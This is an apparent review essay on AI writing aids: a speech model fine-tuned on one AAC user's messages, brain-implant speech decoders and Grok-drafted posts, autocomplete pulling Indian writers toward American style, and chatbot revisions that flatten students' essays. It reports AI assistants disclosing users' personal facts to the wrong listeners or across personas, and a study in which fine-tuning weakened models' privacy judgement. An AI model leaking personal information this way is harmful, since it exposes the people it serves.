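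In other conversations the model was useless. While he helped a friend debug code, it made irrelevant or invented suggestions in 66 of 68 messages. He rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which added five words. In bars it could not follow quick changes of subject. Over the months he noticed that once a topic came up, the model steered him towards familiar wording and narrowed what he might say. Unlike homogenization, this pulled him towards his own past, and retraining on messages written with the model's help would strengthen the effect.

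Weinberg and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of writing. In planned writing, such as a heated argument about politics, the person already knows what to say. A nearly right suggestion then distracts them and may change their argument. In exploratory writing, the person is still working out the thought, and a suggestion can help. They propose that an app could infer the kind of writing from pauses and typing speed. That seems worth trying, although an AAC user may pause because their hand is tired.

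Across 35 diary entries, Weinberg rated the suggestions 3.61 out of 5 for helpfulness and his control over how the app represented his voice 3.94 out of 5. He wrote about 98% of the words himself, so he ought to have felt in control. His control rating is therefore weak evidence of how it would feel to accept a suggestion in every second message.

### The right fact for the wrong listener

Weinberg was telling someone about his family history when the model, after a couple of words, completed the story. The details were accurate, though he had mentioned them only once or twice in seven months of logging. He found this impressive and invasive. One would expect an overfitted model to do this. GenieTalk, the prototype that offers its user her own old sentences, reuses them openly, whereas Weinberg's model gave no sign of where the details came from.

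At other times the model brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic or chatting with a labmate about the weekend. The information was true, and he would have shared it with close friends. Weinberg and colleagues analyse such cases using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*. Under this idea, privacy depends on whether information is passed on according to the norms of the setting where the person shared it, so revealing a fact can violate someone's privacy even if the fact isn't secret.

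His habit of showing people his screen made this worse. Friends read along as he typed, so they saw the ghost text even when he rejected it, and some took it for what he was about to say. One friend told him that since the new app arrived he was always wondering "if you are talking to me or AI is talking to me". The model was writing about one word in fifty, but the friend couldn't tell which. A log of accepted suggestions could identify those words afterwards, but not during the conversation.

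Memorisation explains how the model came to have the facts. It does not explain why they came up in front of the wrong people. For that, the important detail is what the training examples left out. They contained the instruction, the start of a message and its continuation, with nothing about who was listening. The best that a model can learn from such examples is an average over everyone he talks to:

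P(continuation | start) = Σ P(listener | start) × P(continuation | start, listener)

where the sum runs over his listeners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of his messages beginning "This weekend I" go to close friends, and that he mentions a religious occasion in half of those and never to colleagues. A model that had learned his habits perfectly would give the religious occasion a probability of 30% whoever was in front of him. That is too low for his friends and much too high for his colleagues. More data would only make the 30% more precise.

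Weinberg tried to remedy this by telling the model who was listening. The logging app had emoji for marking each message as, for example, joking or angry. He quickly gave this up because marking a message as sarcastic before showing it ruined the sarcasm, and marking it afterwards made him miss the reply. Sorting conversations by place also failed, because one evening in a bar might cover guitar chords, a friend's sick father and a philosophical debate. The team settled for one thread per day.

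Weinberg and colleagues suggest separate models for separate settings, or automatic labels that the user can correct. Separate models would each have less training data. The man's whole log is about 168,000 words, and a model for talking to doctors might get a few hundred of them.

Information can also leak between contexts meant to be separate. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed keeps one persona for nutrition and another for mental health in the same assistant. When they asked it, outside either persona, where to have dinner with a friend, it replied that the restaurant did not fit their diet. Another participant, who researches for clients, found that the assistant had begun to treat a client's details as the participant's own. Seven of the twelve participants nevertheless welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability, because they didn't have to explain it again.

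One participant wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was drawing on, and why. A speech aid could mark suggestions that contain stored personal facts, or hide them until the user asks. Hiding them is safer when other people can read the screen.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless conversations may weaken its sense of what to share. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned several models, including the GPT-4.1-mini that Weinberg used, on 3,000 examples from harmless conversations about emotional situations. They then asked the models to judge, in 493 scenarios, whether sharing some information was appropriate. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 20.4% relative to its score before the training. Training on school maths problems instead caused no measurable loss, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the drop. Scores for general knowledge and for safety on harmful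 tasks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop.

Weinberg's log must have contained a lot of personal and emotional talk. But his model completed sentences, while Goel and colleagues tested models acting as assistants. Their result is a reason to run the same test on a personal speech model, but it doesn't prove that his had the fault. Assistants also leak secrets without such training. *PrivacyBench* (2025) reports that personalized assistants without explicit safeguards did so in 15.80% of test conversations.

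### What one participant can establish

Finding self-censorship like Weinberg's requires a study like this one, because no outside observer could have recorded the jokes he did not make, and a laboratory session would have been too short to change how he spoke to his doorman. A single well-described case is also enough to show that a log of someone's messages is not always a neutral sample of how they talk.

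This study of one user cannot show how common the effect is, or whether it fades. Weinberg was an unusual subject, because he knew that colleagues would analyse the log and that he would publish about it. A user with less reason to think about the data might soon forget the logging, while one whose carer or employer could open the app might censor themselves far more. Weinberg also designed the interface, picked the model and rated the results, so he had reasons to want the system to succeed, though he writes frankly about its failures in the diary.

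Weinberg also never spent a month with an ordinary GPT-4.1-mini in the same app for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the benefit came from his seven months of data. The "doradito" episode raises the possibility that a general model told only that he was a young Argentine researcher in New York who mixes languages would have done nearly as well, without the log or the self-censorship. Personalising a model with a short profile also needs much less data than fine-tuning it.

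An experiment with one participant could compare the fine-tuned model, the ordinary model with a short profile, and no suggestions. The phone could pick one at random each morning without showing which model was running. After a few months, the logs would show which suggestions he accepted and how fast he wrote, and the diary would show on which days he felt misrepresented.

Results for Weinberg would still not carry over to someone who types 8 words a minute. She would be more tempted to accept a nearly right suggestion, so the model's share of her words would probably be well above 2%. Producing the data would also take her more effort, since 168,000 words is 350 hours of typing at her speed, and that would include the effort of typing every joke she held back.

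The result might not last, either. Weinberg and colleagues report that he spent a year refining a synthetic Argentine voice with the company ElevenLabs, and that it made him happier than he had expected after ten years of voices that sounded nothing like him. Then the company updated its model, and the voice began to change accent mid-sentence.

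## A brain implant and a chatbot that drafts replies

Bradford Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells that control the muscles, and can no longer speak. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The implant lets him move a cursor by imagining movements of his hand and jaw. In late April 2025 he posted on X, "I am typing this with my brain," and invited questions.

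One of the answers was long and chatty. It mentioned a cyborg from a science fiction film and said the cursor had once behaved like a drunk mouse. It also contained several em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of chatbot writing. Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had drafted it. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* quotes Smith telling MIT Technology Review, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." Smith had given Grok some text and asked it to produce full answers.

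The implant therefore had no influence on the wording. Smith used his brain signals to move a cursor and enter text, which Grok then expanded. Only Smith knows whether his notes mentioned the drunk mouse.

Smith has been open about borrowing ideas as well as words. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the AI's suggestion, phrased in his voice, to give her a bouquet of carrots, and called it "a creative and funny idea". He has also said he would like a more personal model. Weinberg's three months with one suggest that it would match Smith's phrasing more closely, but that he would have to watch which facts it mentioned to whom.

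### Decoding the words someone tried to say

Casey Harrell also has ALS, but his implant decodes speech. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids of electrodes in the part of his brain that drives the speech muscles. He tries to talk, and a computer writes down the words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he produced 183,060 sentences over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute. He had managed 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter and 6.3 with a mouse he controlled with his head.

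The 256 electrodes record the firing of nearby neurons, and every 20 milliseconds the computer reduces each electrode's signal to two numbers. From these, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds, of silence, and of no new sound. A simple language model, based on how often words follow one another, then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit both the sounds and ordinary English. A larger language model rescores the best candidates, using Harrell's recent sentences as context, and the highest-scoring one appears on his screen.

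The autocorrect rule applies here too, with brain signals in place of keystrokes, so a likely sentence can displace the one he meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks what he wants for his birthday and he tries to say "a goat". The mouth forms g and k in nearly the same way, so the sounds make "goat" only 3 times likelier than "coat". If the language model makes "coat" 50 times likelier as a present, "a coat" becomes about 17 times likelier overall and replaces his joke.

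Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, warn that a language model may outweigh the evidence from the brain when a decoder predicts high-level targets such as meanings. Harrell's decoder predicts sounds, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The resulting mistakes are hard for anyone else to spot. Harrell marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word, and rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only mostly correct. Both are good English. A colleague would have no reason to doubt the first, and the second could be true.

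In answers published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Harrell explains that the decoder does worse on sentences of about three words or fewer because they give it little context. He also suspects that most of his completely wrong sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word", which one would expect with a system that relies on common usage.

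### What 99% accuracy measures

The published figures have improved quickly. In 2023 *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported that a decoder for another person with ALS got 23.8% of words wrong, at 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Harrell's first system reached 97.5% word accuracy over more than eight months, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. By 2026 word accuracy was 99.2%.

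Vocabulary size matters when comparing error rates. The 2023 participant's error rate was 9.1% when the decoder had only 50 words to choose from, but 50 words cover little of what anyone wants to say. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) gives the example of a user who is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words. A system limited to 50 of those words conveys 5% of the intended words even if it decodes them perfectly, while one that covers all 1,000 and is right half the time conveys 50%, despite its much lower reported accuracy.

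Harrell's vocabulary is large enough that this is a minor problem, apart from names and web addresses, which he can spell out. The bigger problem is that the 99.2% comes from a copying task. The researchers showed him a sentence, he tried to say it, and they counted the words that differed. In conversation they didn't know in advance what he meant to say, so they relied on Harrell to rate each sentence himself.

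He marked 53.3% of his sentences completely correct at the first attempt and corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% mostly correct, which by his own rule meant at least two thirds of the words were right, and the remaining sentences were wrong.

One wrong word makes a whole sentence wrong, so the 53.3% for sentences is not directly comparable to the 99.2% for words. Harrell's sentences averaged just under 11 words. He reached 99% accuracy when he made sounds, at about 31 words a minute, but he came to prefer moving his face silently, which tired him less. Silent speech was faster, at about 50 words a minute, but scored 96.5% in the copying task. If that accuracy had held in conversation and errors had been random, about two thirds of his sentences would have been perfect. Possible reasons for the lower actual figure include fatigue, an older decoder for most of the period, and freely chosen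 words that were harder to predict than the researchers' prompts.

We can't tell which from Harrell's ratings. He tried to be strict, even about "cat" versus "cats", and estimated that he pressed the wrong button less than 1% of the time. But Card and colleagues had no independent way to check, and a fluent substitution is the easiest kind of error to miss, especially for someone already thinking about his next remark. They also had no data from periods when he switched on a privacy mode, which may include the conversations he cared about most.

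The earlier trial, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, shows how hard it is to establish afterwards what the speaker meant. Harrell produced 1,189 sentences of his own in its conversation sessions, and the researchers could confirm his intended meaning for 925 of them (77.8%). They did so by asking him, examining the context and looking at the decoded sound probabilities. The last two are much the same evidence that the decoder had used, so they help least when the decoder was confidently wrong.

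A small experiment would give better evidence. A few times a day, Harrell could type the sentence he was about to say on his on-screen keyboard, with the text hidden from the decoder, and then say it. This would take a minute or two per sentence and would show how often he approves something he did not say. He would choose the sentences himself, though they would be less spontaneous than real conversation.

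More people will soon depend on such measurements. In September 2026 Neuralink released a video of Terry, who has ALS and is the third participant in its speech trial (Quintet, 2026, *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*). In November the US regulator allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Regulators use pivotal trials to decide whether a device can go on sale, so whether they test prompted or free speech will affect what companies build.

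### Confirming, correcting and vetoing

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, distinguish control over when a device releases speech from control over its wording. Asking users to confirm each sentence prevents unwanted remarks, but it takes time and they can lose their turn in the conversation. Smith fully controls release, since nothing goes onto X until he posts it, but Grok supplies much of the wording. Harrell comes up with every sentence and has to guard against the decoder changing it.

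*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes how he does so. After each sentence, he uses his eyes to select a rating or open a correction screen, which offers alternatives for the whole sentence or for single words. Over three versions of this screen, the average time he spent on a correction rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds, and the share of sentences he marked fully correct went from 40% to 41% to 59%. He was willing to spend three times as long to get more sentences exactly right, although he still left two in five less than fully correct.

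A language model also supplies the replacement words, so an unusual word may be missing from the list for the same reason the decoder missed it. The keyboard is slow, but it is the only part of the correction screen that doesn't depend on what people usually say. When Harrell typed the replacement himself, 76% of the sentences ended up fully correct, compared with 65% when he used the other editing options.

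Harrell also turns the rating step off three or four times a week when speed matters more, for instance when he may need to talk quickly in an emergency. Smith's case involves the same choice, which the neurologist Eran Klein described to MIT Technology Review as "a trade-off between speed and accuracy". A speech device could offer this choice as a setting, with a quick mode for dinner conversation and a careful one for talking to a doctor or discussing a contract.

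A user's brain activity might serve as a veto on wrong words. In the preprint *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025), Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, and Stanford found that neurons in the speech area fire differently when a user sees a wrong word on the screen. A speech device could use this activity to identify its own errors with up to 86% accuracy. The activity also differed between words that sounded wrong and words with the wrong meaning, which could help a decoder choose a better replacement.

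An accuracy of 86% is good enough to highlight doubtful words but not to delete them. If that figure held equally for right and wrong words, and the decoder got one word in twenty wrong, then in 1,000 words the detector would catch 43 of the 50 errors and raise 133 false alarms. A device that deleted every flagged word would remove about three correct words for each mistake it caught, and the user would have to put them back. If Harrell selects "correct" when the detector signals an error, his selection should stand, because he may have noticed the error and decided that he liked the new word better.

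For cursor implants like Smith's, the warning can come even sooner. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* reports that in four people such signals appeared at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to stray. They could help Smith hit the right key, but not judge a paragraph from Grok, where the problem is not a slip between intention and action.

### Whether approval is enough

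Smith says the text is his because he approved it, and he has a good case. A minister who signs a letter drafted by a civil servant is answerable for it, whoever chose the wording. Likewise, if Grok had invented a detail about the surgery, Smith couldn't have blamed Grok. Demanding more of him than of the minister would be the double standard that AAC users already face.

The argument against is that approval establishes who is responsible for a message, not whose thoughts it contains. When Harrell approves a sentence, he compares it with one he has just tried to say, and he can be right or wrong about the match. Smith may have no earlier sentence to compare a draft with. He decides whether he is happy to send it, and he might have been equally happy with several quite different drafts, so his approval of the drunk mouse shows only that he didn't object to it.

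How much this matters depends on what the reader wanted to know. If a reader asks which movements Smith imagines, the answer only has to be true, so his approval of a draft is enough. But a reader who asks what having the implant is like wants his own account. If Grok chose the phrase "feels wild", it is weak evidence of how the implant felt to Smith, yet readers who had just seen "I am typing this with my brain" had reason to think he chose it. Musk's control of Neuralink, xAI and X adds to the difficulty. Nothing shows that he influenced the replies, but readers can't separate Smith's enthusiasm for the implant from the habits of a chatbot made by another of Musk's companies.

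A line saying that Grok had written the answers from his notes would have dealt with most of this, and posting the notes underneath would have dealt with nearly all of it. Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface* opens with a similar note, in which Card explains that Harrell composed his parts by attempting to speak and to move a cursor. Harrell writes that he hopes people will never read about him again, at least as a phenomenon, and then adds "Evil laugh," which a chatbot asked to tidy the paragraph might well have taken out.

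Harrell's screen also lets him rate a sentence "mostly correct" instead of fully approving or rejecting it. He did this for nearly 48,000 sentences, often because the listener would get the point anyway. Peracha and colleagues note that both the system and the people around him can use the rating to judge how far to trust the words. A draft sent on X has no such rating, whether the sender wrote every word or just found nothing to object to.

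## Autocomplete for writers in India and the United States

The grey text on Weinberg's phone came from a model trained on his own messages. Most people who get such suggestions get them from a general model that has little information about them beyond the words they have just typed. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how suggestions from a general model affect writers. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and limited the study to people who had lived in one country all their lives.

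Participants each wrote four short pieces in English, of at least 50 words apiece. One was about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure and one about a favourite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, while the other 53 people wrote unaided. Whenever a writer with suggestions paused for a tenth of a second, the program fetched up to ten words and showed them in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept them or keep typing to dismiss them.

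| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted (average per piece) | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the AI | 53% | 42% |
| Average time per piece without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per piece with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |

The 65 writers accepted 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. The percentages in the table are higher because they give every piece equal weight, whereas the overall rate gives more weight to pieces typed entirely by hand, in which a writer dismisses dozens of suggestions.

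Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, and the difference between 35% and 30% time savings is well within chance. Agarwal and colleagues nonetheless conclude that Americans gained more, based on each writer's speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. That is a poor measure of how much a suggestion helps, since the speed includes words typed by hand. Someone who writes 30 words a minute and accepts one suggestion scores 30, while someone who writes 40 and accepts four scores 10. A group that accepts more suggestions will tend to score lower, however good the suggestions are.

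The paper's evidence that the suggestions suited Indians less well is also weak. Indians altered at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their pieces and Americans in 59.4%, a gap smaller than its margin of error. The data do support the claim that Indian writers let the AI write more of their text than Americans did.

### Sushi, Christmas and Sylvester Stallone

A cartoon at the start of the paper illustrates the worry: a man wants to write about the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan, the software suggests Sylvester Stallone, and he settles for Stallone. The logs show that GPT-4o did make suggestions like this. The first public figure it suggested to an Indian writer was Western in all but one case, and it never matched the writer's final choice. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

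The man's half is harder to confirm. Of the 36 Indians with suggestions, two wrote about Stallone and three chose sushi, while none of the 24 without suggestions did either. But if the suggestions had no effect, all three who chose sushi would still land in the larger group by chance about one time in five. Nearly the same share chose Christmas with suggestions (5 of 36) as without them (3 of 24).

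The figures for celebrities appear to contain a mistake. According to the text of the paper, the share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% without suggestions to 44% (16 of 36) with them. But the appendix lists every choice, and the Indian names add up to 23 of 36, or 64%. Sixteen is the number of different Indian names on the list. If 64% is right, the suggestions did not draw people away from Indian celebrities. Asking each writer to name a favourite food and person before the editor opened would have shown whether the suggestions changed their choices.

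The suggestions seem to have affected what people wrote about their choices more than the choices themselves. One unaided essay on Diwali describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with suggestions still mentions lamps and fireworks, but it dwells on sweets, gifts, family gatherings and a general happiness that would suit almost any holiday. An unaided essay on biryani specifies the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and a date chutney on the side. The one written with suggestions praises "rich flavors" and aromatic rice. These pairs show how local detail can disappear without anyone writing anything false, but they can't show how often this happened, because different people wrote the essays and the researchers picked the examples.

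### Separating style from content

To measure whether the essays had become more alike, Agarwal and colleagues had an OpenAI model turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text. They then compared essays on the same topic by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Essays by an Indian and an American had an average similarity of 0.48 when both wrote unaided and 0.54 when both had autocomplete suggestions, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity also rose within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

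A rise in similarity does not show which group's writing changed, so the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who had none, and vice versa. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. They did not test whether the two shifts differ reliably. Their significance tests also treat each pair of essays as a separate observation, although the 2,784 unaided pairs come from only 53 people.

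Some researchers distrust this kind of measure. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments off at ten words and again at 150. With an older type of embedding, the extra length alone raised the average similarity from 0.904 to 0.968. The Indian–American comparison largely avoids this problem, because its essays were of similar length and it used a type of embedding that Liu and Shu consider safe for one-off comparisons. But they also found that comments became more alike in weeks of big political news, because people were discussing the same thing. A rise from 0.48 to 0.54 could likewise reflect shared subjects as well as shared phrasing.

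The leave request is better evidence about style, because writers had no food or festival to mention. The researchers trained a simple program to guess from the embedding whether an Indian or an American had written each email. It was right 82.9% of the time for unaided emails and 60% of the time for emails written with suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the aided emails, so the program did only slightly better than that. Some of the differences the program detected may still be in content rather than style, since people in the two countries may give different reasons for taking leave.

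Better grammar doesn't explain the change. The suggestions reduced the errors flagged by a grammar checker by a similar amount in both groups, and the reduction among Indians was not statistically significant. Without suggestions, Indians repeated words more than Americans did, but with suggestions this difference in vocabulary disappeared.

When Navneet and colleagues asked five small models to rewrite whole texts in more professional wording, the models removed 71.5% of the regional markers of politeness and social position, such as "Respected sir", and 37.1% of the regional vocabulary. A reader may notice a missing regional noun and ask about it, but will tend to attribute a missing sign of respect to the writer's own manners.

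### How a default comes to look neutral

Agarwal and colleagues did not tell GPT-4o to write for Americans in their main study. In a preliminary check, its suggestions were Western with or without that instruction. When the text before the cursor contained something Indian, the model switched to Indian suggestions.

A prior learned from mostly American text would behave in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers who never mention biryani produced 80% of the training sentences beginning "My favorite food is", and that 10% of their sentences continue with pizza. The other 20% come from writers who answer biryani 25% of the time and pizza 5% of the time. The model then learns these probabilities:

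pizza: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09

biryani: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

Although the model has learned that biryani is a common answer, an autocomplete program that shows only the most likely continuation will suggest pizza every time. The second group wrote a fifth of the text, but its answer is never suggested. This can happen without any engineer preferring pizza, and nothing on the screen marks the suggestion as one community's answer. The Indian writer has to type extra letters to correct the program's assumption, which the American writer never notices.

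Grammar correction can treat one community's habits as neutral in the same way. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) describes an essay whose author, probably a Hindi speaker, kept introducing claims with "As we know". The phrase is grammatical and fits patterns that linguists have described in Indian English, where it presents a claim as shared knowledge. A language model asked to correct the grammar fixed the errors but also removed some uses of the phrase.

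Asking for another variety by name doesn't reliably help. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), the linguist Christian Mair says that the models he tried could not keep up even British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. Maria Kuteeva, another linguist in the paper, asked ChatGPT to put the abstract of an academic paper into Nigerian English. The result was close to Nigerian Pidgin, full of words like "wahala" (trouble), and no journal would accept it as an abstract. These are individual trials, and newer models may do better, but they suggest that a Nigerian academic might have to choose between standard American English and a caricature, when she writes standard Nigerian English at work.

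### Later experiments and newer models

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the experiment for 149 new participants, still with GPT-4o. Among those who simply received suggestions, the AI supplied 51% of the Indians' text, close to the earlier 53%, and 22% of the Americans' text, about half the earlier figure. The gap between the countries reappeared and was larger, though its size evidently depends on details of the set-up or on how wary people have become.

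Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about topics such as family, work and religion. The AI's share of the text was 24% among people who saw the chart just before writing and had not yet answered the questions themselves, compared with 36% among people who saw no chart. Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values on the chart, so the chart probably worked as a general reminder that the software is not neutral. Showing people how the AI's answers differed from their own did not reliably reduce the AI's share.

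Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, used newer models and a different pair of countries. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American office workers wrote emails to a boss in their own languages, once unaided, once starting from a blunt draft and once starting from an indirect, apologetic one. The researchers generated candidate drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and chose the pairs that differed most. They counted signs of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

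Japanese writers used 3.7 fewer of these markers with the blunt draft, and Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect one. Each group's score barely changed with the other draft. So AI can make Americans write more like Japanese employees as readily as the reverse. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture.

Much of that is arithmetic. On average, writers kept between 87% and 95% of the words in every condition. If someone keeps a share *r* of a draft, the style of their email shifts by roughly

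r × (draft's score − writer's own score)

With *r* near 0.9 throughout, people who start further from the draft move further toward it. This doesn't require any special susceptibility to foreign manners, and the same would presumably apply to Indians given American suggestions. The figures also leave out people who didn't ask for both drafts, including 36% of the Americans. One of them preferred to write "from how I really felt".

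The default therefore matters a great deal, and it varies with the model and the language of the prompt. GPT-5.5's candidate drafts contained 7.3 markers of indirectness per 100 words, and Claude's contained 10.3. Prompts in Japanese produced more indirect drafts than prompts in English, with 10.5 markers against 7.8. A Japanese worker gets some adjustment just by using Japanese, but an Indian worker who writes to her boss in English gives the model no such signal.

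### "It wasn't built for us"

American English also has several varieties. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own grammar and vocabulary, though its speakers live in the country whose usage is the default. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools and then watched them use the tools. Each participant spent three minutes typing gossip in Google Docs as if texting a best friend, then talked through the program's corrections. The interviewer pasted the story into ChatGPT and asked it to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

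Participants complained most about corrections to things they had spelled correctly. Word processors underlined a man's middle name, and several people said that names common among Black Americans get a red line while names they think of as white rarely do. Another participant asked about the red lines, "it's incorrect to who?" A woman who writes "on fleek", meaning exactly right, said software misses such expressions "because it wasn't built for us". She expected it to ask whether she meant "flake".

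Some of them were no happier with ChatGPT's attempt to write AAVE. One woman gave it an "A for effort". Another said it seemed to draw on 1970s films with Black characters and called it "almost disrespectful".

These faults need different fixes. A red line under a surname usually means the name is missing from a word list, which a company can correct cheaply. More training text might improve a poor imitation of AAVE, but not everyone wants that. Two participants wanted software that could converse in AAVE, while others thought the language should stay within the community.

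Many of the same people also valued the polish. They used the tools for emails to colleagues and business contacts, and one thought the tools could help an applicant get past automated screening. The woman who brought up "fleek" said she used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to sound "a little bit more intelligent", and that with it "you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person". She added that she doesn't equate the two herself.

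Interviews with thirteen people can show what kinds of problems arise but not how common those problems are. Twelve of the participants were under 35, ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and some were recruited through the lead researcher's social media and group chats. The interviewers asked participants to describe Black American culture before discussing the software's faults, which may have encouraged them to explain those faults in terms of race.

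### When the writer wants a wide audience

A shared standard is useful. A scholar in Mongolia who wants readers in twenty countries is better off with an English that all of them have studied, and those readers will hardly care whose English it was originally. Iker Erdocia, another contributor to Ugwuanyi and colleagues, thinks AI tools can be particularly helpful to early-career and multilingual researchers with little other support, although he is agnostic about grander claims that AI democratises publishing. The burden is uneven, since people who grew up with the standard don't have to learn it. But a tool that makes it easier for everyone else to learn or imitate the standard looks like a gain.

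This argument works for spelling and verb agreement, and it may justify replacing "do the needful" in a letter to Toronto, but it does not justify removing the details about Diwali. A reader who knows nothing about the festival learns more from the goddess and the earthen lamps than from a mention of sweets and family gatherings. A wide audience is a reason to explain local details, perhaps in more standard grammar, and deleting them helps neither the writer nor the unfamiliar reader.

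The writer also has to want to reach the wider audience. The only reader specified in Agarwal and colleagues' four tasks was a boss, and none of the participants had asked to sound American. The people Basoah and colleagues interviewed sought polish when they wrote to coworkers but resented it when they texted friends.

Even a writer who freely chooses the standard affects other people, because every text written in it adds to the data from which later models learn their default, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. And someone who expects a recruiter to mark down anything else isn't choosing very freely. The preferred style can also go out of favour. Esther Airemionkhale, a doctoral researcher who took part in the discussion by Ugwuanyi and colleagues, now avoids "delve" and "underscore" in case reviewers think a chatbot wrote her paper.

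### Who should choose the standard

At present, the companies that build the models mostly choose which variety a model writes in, often without meaning to, through the text they train it on. Speakers of each variety could choose instead. *DialectLLM* (2026), a system for generating dialogue in different dialects, gave Nigerian annotators a list of features such as "Sarah and me are going to the market" and had them mark whether it would be better for a model to use each one when it writes or talks in Nigerian English. This is useful to ask separately, because people may want software to understand a phrase without using it. But the disagreement among the 13 Black Americans suggests that a majority vote would leave many speakers of a dialect with a tool they dislike.

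When a text goes out under one person's name, that person has the best claim to choose its style. The software could follow the words already on the page, as GPT-4o did once an Indian writer had given it something Indian. Setting the style by country would be cruder. Sakai and colleagues warn that automatic adaptation can stereotype people. The same person may also need different styles, as when an engineer in Pune writes to a client in Texas and then to her aunt.

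A sensible default would leave alone any word or name the writer has used on purpose and offer the standard version on request. This would be less convenient for some people. One woman Basoah and colleagues interviewed said her parents, who learned English as a second language, dictate their messages and rely on the underlining to catch words the software has misheard. They would have to turn corrections on once, whereas other participants have to dismiss a correction whenever they type their own names.

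## Asking a chatbot to edit a finished text

An autocomplete program has to guess what someone wants to say from the few words before the cursor. A chatbot editing a finished draft has the whole argument in the writer's own words, so one would expect it to distort the argument and the wording less.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this on 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, as if for a local newspaper, then revised it after getting comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

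The models received one of five instructions: revise the essay generally, make a "minimal" revision, revise it for grammar, finish it from its opening, or expand on its ideas.

| Change from the first draft | Students' own revisions | Models, general revision | Models, "minimal" revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | usually under 5% either way | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |
| Adjectives | usually under 5% either way | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |
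| Vocabulary score | about 0.2–0.3 | 0.48 for Claude | 0.57–0.62 |

The vocabulary score, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word use diverges. For general revisions, Claude's score was the lowest of the three models, and GPT-5 mini's was nearly triple the students'. The models also increased positive emotional words by 37–54% and negative ones by 24–38%. The missing pronouns matter because many students argued from their own experience, and the models tended to replace "I" with general statements about society.

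### What the models had to do

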